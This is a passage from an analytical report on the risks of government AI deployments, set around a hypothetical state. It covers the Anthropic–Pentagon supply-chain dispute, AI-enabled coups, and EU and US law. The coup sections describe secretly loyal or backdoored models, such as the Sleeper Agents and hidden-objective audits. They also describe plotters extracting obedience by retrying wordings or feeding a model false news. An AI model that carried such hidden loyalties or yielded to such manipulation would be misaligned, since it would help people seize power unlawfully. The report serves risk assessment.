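American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and to attack computer networks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Under those terms, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

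That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably and mistakes could be grave. The company also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

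The Pentagon held that the state decides which lawful uses to make of its tools. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. His department also said it didn't want to do what Anthropic feared. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. The argument was therefore more about who could forbid something later than about the Pentagon's stated plans.

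Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack has good reason to reject that arrangement. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, apparently a reference to the call to Palantir about the Maduro raid. Lin noted that Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and that Amodei had told the department Anthropic did not object to it.

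Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the wider case for the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. Planners can't be sure how the company will interpret a word like "autonomous" in a situation nobody foresaw. This is a strong reason to avoid such a contract, but it doesn't by itself justify punishing the company for refusing different terms.

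On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

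### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9, in separate courts. Lin suspended one on March 26 and ruled against it on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law in question covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or secretly subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is neither sabotage nor secret subversion. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

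Part of the case concerned whether a supplier can still control a model after a government has installed it, which matters to any government buying one. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic showed, and the government didn't dispute, that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It also couldn't see what users typed. The government then argued that the company might deliver a sabotaged new version.

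The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that this second law also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that the government didn't have to show malice. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could influence it through updates. The majority also attributed the designation to the failed negotiations, not to Anthropic's public statements, and accepted that the approaching war with Iran had made the matter urgent.

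At the hearing in May, two of the judges had stressed how unpredictable such models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who called Claude "a fundamental black box". This is true of every large language model, and according to Lin's order the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. If a supplier is a security risk because it can influence its model through updates, a government could call every supplier of these models a security risk.

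Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that this one will, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

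In the latest reports, from late November 2026, the court hadn't decided whether to rehear the case, and the second designation remained in force. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes a November 20 television interview in which Michael defended the designation and said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions, as he described them, are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations.

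### The cost of replacing a model in use

The US government, not Anthropic, ended the company's relationship with the Pentagon, and the government still needed the product for months afterwards. A state that worries only about a supplier withdrawing could overlook the risk that its own political decision will force it to replace a model.

The time needed to replace the model depended on how deeply an agency had built it into its work. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Nearly nine months after the order, Michael said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities" or for the other work that Anthropic refuses, which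 leaves open whether it used Claude for anything else. The court cases may have slowed the change, so these dates are only a rough guide to how long a replacement takes.

Contractors had to look for Claude inside their own products. Trade associations told Lin's court that the government's actions had disrupted their members' work, and that some members would have to redesign what they sold to the Pentagon. A government can therefore depend on a model it never bought directly. Norland's description sheets should cover the models its contractors use as well as its own.

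Norland would have a harder time replacing a supplier than the Pentagon, which had other large American suppliers ready and has since signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. If Norland ran one general system and lost its developer, it would have to replace and retest the model in all six functions at once, compared with two under the several-suppliers design. Staff would also have to rewrite the instructions, reconnect the tools and repeat any military training the old model had received, since its adjustments wouldn't automatically carry over to a new one.

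Narrow systems aren't always easier to replace, though. Several companies sell general models that can do roughly the same office work, but perhaps only one makes a classifier that fits Norland's radar. If that contractor went bankrupt, Norland could wait years for a substitute. The several-suppliers design has an advantage here, because Norland could test developer B's model on logistics and keep it ready in case developer A left.

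### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, could cut off its customer's services because they ran in its own data centres. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company had found evidence for parts of the report in its own business records, without reading the customer's files.

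Microsoft's action may have had little effect on the unit. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted. Stored recordings are relatively easy to copy to another provider, but moving a welfare system whose staff, instructions and tools all depend on one model would take much longer.

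Many people would be glad that Microsoft could stop a surveillance programme, but they might worry if a company used the same power against a ministry that pays benefits. A government may also force a company to act. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court. Norland would probably buy its model abroad, so the supplier could also come under pressure from its home government. Norland has no law like the US Defense Production Act that could compel a foreign company.

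Norland can protect itself against a sudden cut-off by running the model on its own computers, under a contract that lets it keep using the installed version. It would still need new versions, because an old model doesn't get security fixes and the neighbour has more time to learn how to fool it. The installed copy gives Norland time to change suppliers. Norland should be able to finish the change for welfare payments before the copy becomes unsafe, but it can't count on that in a war.

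## Judging who gains control of the state

Even if no outsider can steal, corrupt or withdraw Norland's AI, someone inside the state still gives it orders. An assessor should ask who could use it to take power unlawfully, or to keep power after losing an election. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy.

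### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can govern alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out his decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse an order, resign, tell a newspaper or work slowly, so a ruler who wants to break the law has to win over enough of them. If AI can do their jobs, whoever directs it can break the law with fewer supporters, and can later replace even the allies who helped.

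Refusal to follow orders helped protect South Korea's democracy in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that he hadn't carried out an order to drag lawmakers out of the building, and the lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their duties half-heartedly.

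Davidson and his co-authors mention an older American case. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, but the next official in line carried out the order. The resignations caused an uproar that helped end Nixon's presidency ten months later. They didn't save the prosecutor's job, because Nixon could keep asking until he found one willing official.

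### One hundred officers or one model

Suppose someone gives an unlawful order to arrest Norland's opposition leaders, and the order works only if all 100 officers involved comply. Each officer has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, even though each officer is 95% likely to obey.

If copies of one model replace the officers, they have the same training and receive the same order, so they in effect make only one decision. If the model refuses 5% of the time, the order would be carried out 95% of the time.

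A single model could also protect Norland better than the 100 officers do. If it refused unlawful orders 99.9% of the time, it would obey this one only 0.1% of the time, and when it refused, it would refuse in every barracks at once. To match the officers, it would have to refuse at least 99.4% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that would take about 500 different unlawful orders with no case of obedience, and the model would have to treat the tests as real.

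But the figure of 0.6% depends on assumptions that may be badly wrong.

| Who has to comply | Assumption about refusals | Chance the order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 officers | Each refuses 5% of the time, independently | 0.6% |
| All 100 officers | Half the time nobody refuses; otherwise each refuses 10% of the time | 50% |
| Any 90 of the 100 officers | Each refuses 5% of the time, independently | 99% |
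| Copies of one model | The model refuses 5% of the time | 95% |
| Copies of one model | The model refuses 99.9% of the time | 0.1% |
| Copies of one model | The model refuses 95% of the time, but plotters can try 100 wordings | 99.4% |

Officers don't decide independently, because they hear the same news, trust the same commanders and watch what their colleagues do. Davidson and colleagues cite research showing that coups often succeed because they look inevitable, which discourages opposition. In the table's second row, the plotters have a story that convinces every officer half the time. Each officer still refuses 5% of the time on average, but the order succeeds about 80 times as often as in the first row.

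In the third row, the plotters no longer need everyone. If 90 officers are enough, a refusal rate of 5% hardly protects Norland. Human refusal is a strong safeguard only when an order needs nearly everyone's help or when people are quite likely to refuse.

Assuming that all copies of a model would make the same decision is also a simplification. In the nuclear crisis tests by Jensen and colleagues, models often changed their answers when asked the same question again, so some copies might obey an order that others refuse. That variation could help the plotters, who could try different wordings on a private copy until one worked. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one of 100 would almost certainly succeed. Plotters could not make 100 attempts to persuade the same colonel, because the colonel would tell someone. Davidson and his co-authors add that an AI system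 usually knows less about its situation than a person would, so plotters could also deceive it with false news.

A general system could make officers less likely to refuse to join a coup, even if it replaced none of them. One scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack the adviser, and it tells all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If Norland's commanders used advisers from several suppliers, plotters would have to hack more than one, and contradictory advice might lead an officer to phone someone to check.

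### How few troops past coups needed

Coup plotters have sometimes needed very few soldiers. Davidson and colleagues cite three cases from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. If so few people can be enough, a plotter wouldn't need to wait until AI had replaced a whole army.

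These numbers come from coups that succeeded at least briefly, so they leave out small groups that loyal troops stopped. M'Ba's case also shows that seizing a palace is easier than keeping it, since French troops put him back in power within days. That coup took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as *AI-Enabled Coups* states. None of the three countries was a long-established democracy, where even attempted coups are rare because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

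Small coups succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene, and soldiers may hold back because they are afraid, confused or convinced that the coup is popular. AI gives a plotter another way to keep them from intervening. Norland's logistics system carries out routine orders without approval. Someone who controlled it could deliver fuel and ammunition to one battalion loyal to the coup and delay deliveries to three others, whose commanders might blame a software fault until it was too late to intervene. An assessor who looked only at weapons would miss this. Any of the four designs could have this weakness, because it comes from the authority Norland has given the logistics system and not from the type of AI.

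### Singular loyalty

*Singular loyalty* means that an AI system openly obeys one person or small group above the law and the institution. Davidson and colleagues don't expect armies to choose this deliberately in most cases. They expect pressure to make military and government systems follow the law, but think several things could weaken that pressure.

Leaders have reasons to want obedient systems even if they don't plan to seize power, and their real authority makes their demands sound reasonable. For example, a head of state who formally commands the armed forces can argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief. In one scenario in the report, an army under threat of war hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict.

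The right behaviour is also difficult to specify. If Norland's prime minister declares an emergency and its supreme court rules the declaration invalid, a system has to decide which of them to obey. Current military AI doesn't have to make that judgement because it follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If the operators are removed, either the system makes the judgement or nobody does. Generals may not be willing to let it refuse an order that they consider legal, and a system trained on the letter of the law might accept a loophole that any officer would recognise as absurd.

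The most likely danger may be a system that nobody has trained or tested on judging who gains control of the state. Davidson and his co-authors think an army is more likely to deploy such a system than one built for a coup, and that it might then obey an order to take part in one. Norland's testers could start with plainly illegal orders, then try orders on which the court and the prime minister disagree.

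The design determines how many functions a disloyal instruction can affect. If one general system runs all six functions, a central administrator could add one sentence to its standing instructions telling it to put the prime minister's orders first in all of them. With separate deployments, the administrators of six offices would each have to add that sentence. A narrow radar classifier cannot interpret such a sentence, and an officer must still approve each launch.

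### Secret loyalty

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one actor's interests. A secretly loyal system would work out how to help that actor even in situations nobody had planned for, and would otherwise do its job well. Hidden triggers that an outside attacker might plant, by contrast, produce only a few prearranged responses.

Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is the most likely person to seize control of the state, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also do it. At present the plotter would need help from skilled staff, any of whom might object. This would become much easier once AI does most of the company's research. The chief executive could then tell AI systems that obey only him to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would help build their successors,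 and an army might eventually buy one.

No one has demonstrated a secret loyalty this sophisticated. In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors described the deception that developers could train into models as basic and easy to discover. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments planted simple triggers, which is much easier than instilling such a loyalty. Still, a hidden aim can be hard to find from the outside. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, while the one that could only question the model failed. A government that buys a commercial model can usually only question it, or at most inspect its weights as well.

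As with poisoned training data, using two developers should limit how many of Norland's functions a secret loyalty could affect. But if both developers had used the same company's AI to build their products, that AI could have put the same loyalty into both, and Norland couldn't tell this from its contracts. Narrow systems are safer here, but not completely safe. A radar classifier can't plot, but its developer could have trained it to label certain aircraft as friendly, which might be all a plotter needed from it.

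### Exclusive access

This risk can arise even if the state deploys no AI. If only a few people can use the most capable models, they might gain a huge advantage in hacking, strategy, propaganda or weapons design. Davidson and colleagues expect access to become more concentrated because the cost of training leading models is rising, governments may merge AI projects for security reasons, and companies will keep dangerous abilities from the public. Inside a company, AI systems could replace the human researchers who now use the newest models every day, leaving only a handful of executives with access.

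A short lead could matter a lot if AI began to improve itself. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years. If that happened, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have a lead comparable to ChatGPT's over GPT-2. This is one researcher's forecast about something that hasn't happened, so it is weak evidence.

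Developers have already restricted access to AI models for good reasons. In 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It let selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use the model for defence, which gave them time to repair their systems. But this left a private company to decide who could prepare for such attacks, and no law governed its choice.

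Norland could itself create a smaller version of the problem. Suppose the prime minister's office can question the general system about every file the state holds, while parliament's researchers have only a public chatbot. Before each debate, the government could search decades of regulations for a power it had forgotten and prepare an answer to every objection. The opposition might not know which documents to ask for. Separate deployments would reduce this advantage, because no single office could search all the files.

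The three risks also reinforce each other. A leader with sole access to a very capable AI adviser could ask it which military systems would obey him in a coup, while past plotters had to guess which officers would.

### Surveillance and selective enforcement

A government can hold on to power without a coup by using AI to turn its ordinary powers against its opponents. Davidson and colleagues point out that states rarely use many of their legal powers in full because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour would remove that limit, and a leader could then decide whose minor offences to pursue.

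Suppose Norland's law requires benefit claimants to report any change in income within 14 days, and 30% of them have missed the deadline at least once. Caseworkers used to have time for only the worst cases. A minister now tells the AI system to check 5,000 claimants who signed a petition against the government. At 1,000 claims an hour, it finishes in an afternoon, and about 1,500 people lose a payment. Every decision is correct under the rules, so a claimant who appeals will probably lose. The minister abused the system by choosing whom to check, and people can detect this only by comparing the signatories with other claimants.

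Norland's tax system would be harder to abuse in this way because it only advises. An inspector still has to examine each return, so the number of inspectors limits how many people the government can harass. Now suppose the minister wants to punish the petition's organisers through welfare, tax and border control together.

| Design | Who would have to help set it up | What other staff might notice |
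|---|---|---|
| Separate narrow systems | Administrators at three agencies, and probably programmers to write new rules | A list of names arriving at each agency |
| One general system | One central administrator | Recommendations that look routine |
| One model in separate deployments | Administrators at three agencies | A list of names arriving at each agency |
| Several suppliers | Administrators at three agencies, and programmers for the narrow border system | A list of names arriving at each agency |

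Under the general system, the minister might not need a list, since the model could identify the organisers from the state's records. Inspectors and border guards would still carry out part of the plan, but each would see a plausible recommendation about one person and have no reason to refuse.

### Control of the civil service

Civil servants can slow down an unlawful policy, ask for written orders or report it. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a head of state could remove this check by replacing them with loyal AI systems, and that doing so would matter most in bodies meant to restrain the government, such as an electoral commission. Some American lawyers hold that the president controls the entire executive branch, but no president can personally supervise millions of employees. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that AI could give the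 president that control in practice.

The most discussed attempt to remake a civil service with AI is that of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that cut staff and budgets across federal agencies in 2025 under Elon Musk's unofficial leadership. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, September 2025) that Musk's vision of an AI-run government had much more to do with consolidating power than with helping the public. DOGE planned to use an AI tool to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. The administration avoided or ignored transparency and privacy requirements and fired independent inspectors general, and for months it was unclear who was responsible for what DOGE did.

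Schneier and Sanders openly criticize the administration, and their account suggests that AI did little of the work. They found few successful examples of automation and little money saved, and it was people who fired the inspectors and cut the staff. The episode is therefore better evidence that a government may remove human checks while it introduces AI than that AI can run a government without those checks.

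They argue that the effects of AI depend on the people who use it, and that another administration could have used the same technology to translate public services or speed up the first review of disability claims. They don't conclude that governments should avoid AI. Their argument is true of a single office, but it is less reassuring about one general system, because every later government would inherit the system and the power it gives.

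### Narrow tools have already helped autocrats

If Norland bought only narrow systems, it would avoid some of these dangers but not all. Chinese police have used facial recognition, a narrow tool, for years. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) compared records of protests with government purchases of facial-recognition software across China. Local authorities bought more of it after unrest, and places that bought more had less unrest afterward.

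Places that buy such software also differ in other ways, so the researchers used the fact that people protest more in some kinds of weather than in others. Weather that favoured protest led to less protest where the police had more of the software. This makes a causal effect more plausible, though the authorities may have tightened control in other ways at the same time.

In Norland, a national face-recognition network with a database of residents could therefore be more dangerous to opponents than a general model that drafts letters. The network replaces the people who watch a crowd, but officers still have to make the arrests and can refuse. A general system with enough authority could take over more of the steps from identifying a protester to punishing him, such as stopping his benefits or blocking his passport.

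### How far away the coup scenarios are

Davidson and colleagues say that all three of their risk factors depend on AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote in April 2025. They assume systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and several of their scenarios need robots that can fully replace soldiers. An official could reasonably object that these risks don't apply to the system Norland is buying, which is meant to pay benefits and order spare parts.

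The objection is strongest for a coup by a robot army, which nobody could stage today. It is weaker for hacking, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, although that fell far short of seizing control of a country's weapons. It is weakest for administration, because a system can penalise the signatories of a petition just by comparing two lists and applying a rule about deadlines. Robodebt did something not much harder with simple arithmetic.

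Norland should ask who will control an AI system when it buys the system, because a government that has come to enjoy that control will be reluctant to give it up. Norland might sign a ten-year contract for a system that only advises commanders, then receive a more capable model every few months. Parliament would have approved the first version but not what the later ones could do.

### When leaders want a responsive state

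Officials also refuse orders that they ought to obey, so needing the cooperation of many officials can block lawful orders just as it can block unlawful ones. Suppose Norland's voters elect a party that promises to double child benefit, and some senior officials think the policy foolish. They might delay the guidance, ask for another study and wait for the next election. If the policy needs 100 officials and each independently has a 5% chance of obstructing it, there is only a 0.6% chance that none of them will.

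An elected government has a good reason to want systems that carry out its decisions, because voters chose the members of parliament who pass a law on child benefit, for example, and not the officials who dislike it. Officials have used refusal to protect their own budgets and prejudices as well as the constitution, although critics of AI in government sometimes write as if every refusal were heroic.

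A responsive system and a personally loyal one behave differently only when the leader acts unlawfully or loses office. Norland's auditors could test which kind they have by giving the system an order from the prime minister, adding a court ruling that forbids it, and checking whether the system stops. They could then simulate the morning after an election and check whether it obeys the new prime minister and refuses the old one.

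These tests won't settle cases in which the law itself is unclear. In those cases, officials who hesitate give courts and journalists time to react. A system that changes 600,000 benefit payments overnight leaves them no such time, even if it has no harmful goal, so its speed matters as well as its loyalty.

### One command for many machines

A country can also centralise control of its autonomous weapons while using many different AI systems. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer would lead. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* (The Vanguard USA) explains that such authorities mean control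 over people, money and equipment purchasing. Combatant commands normally only direct forces in operations.

The plan doesn't require one general AI, or even one type of drone. In an October letter quoted by MeriTalk, the leaders of Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, wrote that "the goal is not a particular drone" and that regional commanders should each choose their own mix of systems, because the Pacific and Europe have different needs. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that the army, navy and other services would also each have a component command.

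It is less clear how much one headquarters would control. Hegseth has said the command would become the department's main buyer of autonomous technology. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, the defence analyst Mark Cancian says letting the command take over drone operations for all the services would be "a very bad idea", because drones have to work closely with the forces around them. He is concerned with military effectiveness rather than coups, but leaving drone operations with the services would also keep more commanders involved in any order to use the drones.

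Some senators want more uniformity. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, in section 917 of its version of the annual defence bill. Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* reports that the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, said the command would standardise how all the armed services use unmanned systems in combat. Critics quoted in the article expect duplication and a headquarters that keeps seeking a larger role.

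In early December 2026 the command still didn't exist, and its prospects in Congress were poor. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes shaky support for it in the defence bill. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take over both chambers. Funding was also doubtful. The Pentagon had asked for about $54 billion for the group that would help launch the command, as part of a separate $350 billion spending package. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the package "is not going to happen", though he thought a version with around $100 billion for defence had a better chance.

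The Pentagon is going ahead with its Autonomous Warfare Command anyway. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo that sets deadlines of January 7 for sending the president a nominee for commander and October 1, 2027 for having the command working. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass a law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The secretary, Pete Hegseth, could then set up part of the command using powers he already has, which would give Congress less say over how much control the command gains.

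None of this shows that anyone intends to misuse the command, and people still operate the drones and pass on the orders. But if one headquarters chose the control software and wrote the operating rules for every type of drone, fewer people could refuse an order, even if 20 companies had built the machines. Norland could make the same mistake with six separate narrow systems if it gave one officer the administrator accounts for all of them. An assessor therefore needs to count both the models and the people who could block an unlawful order.

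## Checking the deployment against existing law

Norland's parliament might assume that some law already forbids the most dangerous of these arrangements, and an assessor can check this by listing the rules that bind each function on its description sheet. The list should show whether each rule is a statute, a treaty, an internal order that a minister can change, or only a promise. The assessor then has to check whether using one general system instead of many narrow ones changes which rules apply, because most rules on AI depend on a system's purpose, and the general system has six purposes.

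### Norland as an EU member

Suppose Norland belongs to the European Union, whose main AI law is the AI Act of 2024. Article 2(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act's *Recital 24*, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the lawmakers' reasons, including that public international law is better suited to military AI.

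The Act's heaviest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, including decisions on public benefits, several kinds of police work, and the assessment of people at borders.

| Function | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Air defence, target recommendation, military logistics | Outside the Act if the system has no other purpose |
| Welfare payments | High-risk, because the AI grants and stops benefits |
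| Tax audits | Usually not high-risk, because the Act separates tax administration from policing |
| Border control | High-risk when the AI assesses travellers, but not when it only checks their documents |

The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test its accuracy, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. A ministry has to assess how the system will affect people's rights before using it. A claimant who loses her benefit can demand an explanation of the AI's part in the decision.

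These high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed them that July. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a page from a compliance company, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the design changed significantly before then. On those terms, a ministry that switched on its welfare system in November 2027 instead of January 2028 could gain more than two and a half years to comply.

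Since February 2025, the law has banned using AI to score people on their behaviour or character over time if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. If Norland's general system rated every resident's reliability from benefit and tax records, and border control used the rating to choose whom to question, Norland would probably break this ban. The wrong fraud flag that spread from welfare to border control is a harder case, because a single flag may not count as a score.

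### When one system has civil and military purposes

Recital 24 also covers systems with mixed purposes. If a developer sells a system for both an excluded purpose and a civilian one, the Act applies to the system and the developer has to meet the requirements, but the army's own use stays outside the Act. If an army lends a purely military system to a civilian office, even temporarily, the office has to make sure the system complies. A recital only guides how courts read a law, but the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) supports the same reading.

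With one general system, the Act would therefore cover Norland's model when it decides a claim but not when it ranks a target, although both jobs use the same memory. The logs that show why border guards stopped a woman might also contain military secrets, so the government could refuse to release them to Norland's own inspectors, just as it could with foreign ones. Separate deployments would avoid this problem.

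Norland might also try to exempt border control from the AI Act by calling it national security. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, argues that national and public security are hard to tell apart, and that the Act's exclusion for national security conflicts with earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a state can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The court might read this exclusion just as narrowly, so an assessor should treat border control as covered.

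Privacy law does more than the AI Act to limit the merging of functions. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled against Romanian authorities that had passed people's tax data to the health insurance fund without telling the taxpayers. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system that combined records from many agencies to find likely benefit fraud, partly because outsiders couldn't check how it worked. A citizen of Norland could cite these judgments to challenge a shared pool of data. The judgments would be little help if a faulty update affected six offices that ran the same model but kept their data separate.

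### American rules for military AI

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal order, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that a commander can do this without manual control, by assessing the situation and deploying a weapon that then operates by itself.

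Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Under a law for the 2026 fiscal year, the department must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons. But the executive branch can rewrite the directive that requires the review. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and three months after that deadline no revised version seems to be public.

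The directive's scope is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If Norland's forces were American, none of their three military functions would clearly need the senior review. Air defence would probably avoid it because an officer approves each launch. Target recommendation and logistics aren't weapons, although errors in a target list can kill as many people as a faulty weapon.

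Congress has ordered a broader check, but it is slow. By June 2027 a Pentagon team must produce a standard framework for assessing AI models, and by January 2028 the department must use it on every major system. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. That threshold would include a chatbot that answers questions about travel expenses but exclude a targeting tool with 40 users. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users.

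### American civilian agencies

Civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes an AI system as *high-impact* when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, keep monitoring them, train the staff who oversee them and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to make these systems comply or stop using them, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive particular requirements in writing. Norland's welfare system would certainly be high-impact, and border control probably would be too.

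The memorandum doesn't apply to AI used as part of a *national security system*. American law defines that term to include any system whose function involves intelligence work or the command of military forces. One part of the definition excludes routine business such as payroll and logistics, but a single system that paid benefits and also ranked targets could fall under another part. An agency might then argue that the whole system was exempt, including the part that decided welfare claims.

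Merging civil and military work could therefore have opposite effects in the EU and the United States. In the EU, adding welfare work to a military system makes civilian rules apply to that use. In the United States, adding target recommendation to a welfare system could give officials an argument that civilian rules no longer apply. No court has tested this argument, and a judge might reject it because M-25-21 applies based on how an agency uses the AI. An American assessor should still get a written answer on whether the rules apply before approving a shared system.

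A separate privacy law would remain more effective after the merger. Since 1988, US federal agencies have generally needed a written agreement before matching computer records to check who is entitled to benefits. They must also verify a match independently before stopping a payment. A rule like this would have prevented many of Robodebt's false debts, but the law regulates the matching of records and not the model that does it.

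American law also limits the use of soldiers as police. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The Insurrection Act is the biggest exception, and other laws let the military lend equipment to the police and pass on information from its normal operations. Suppose Norland had the same law and its army ran the general system that selects travellers for questioning. The law would restrict that system much less clearly than it restricts soldiers, because no soldier would stop anyone and the government could describe the selections as information.

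### The defence bill and the White House accord

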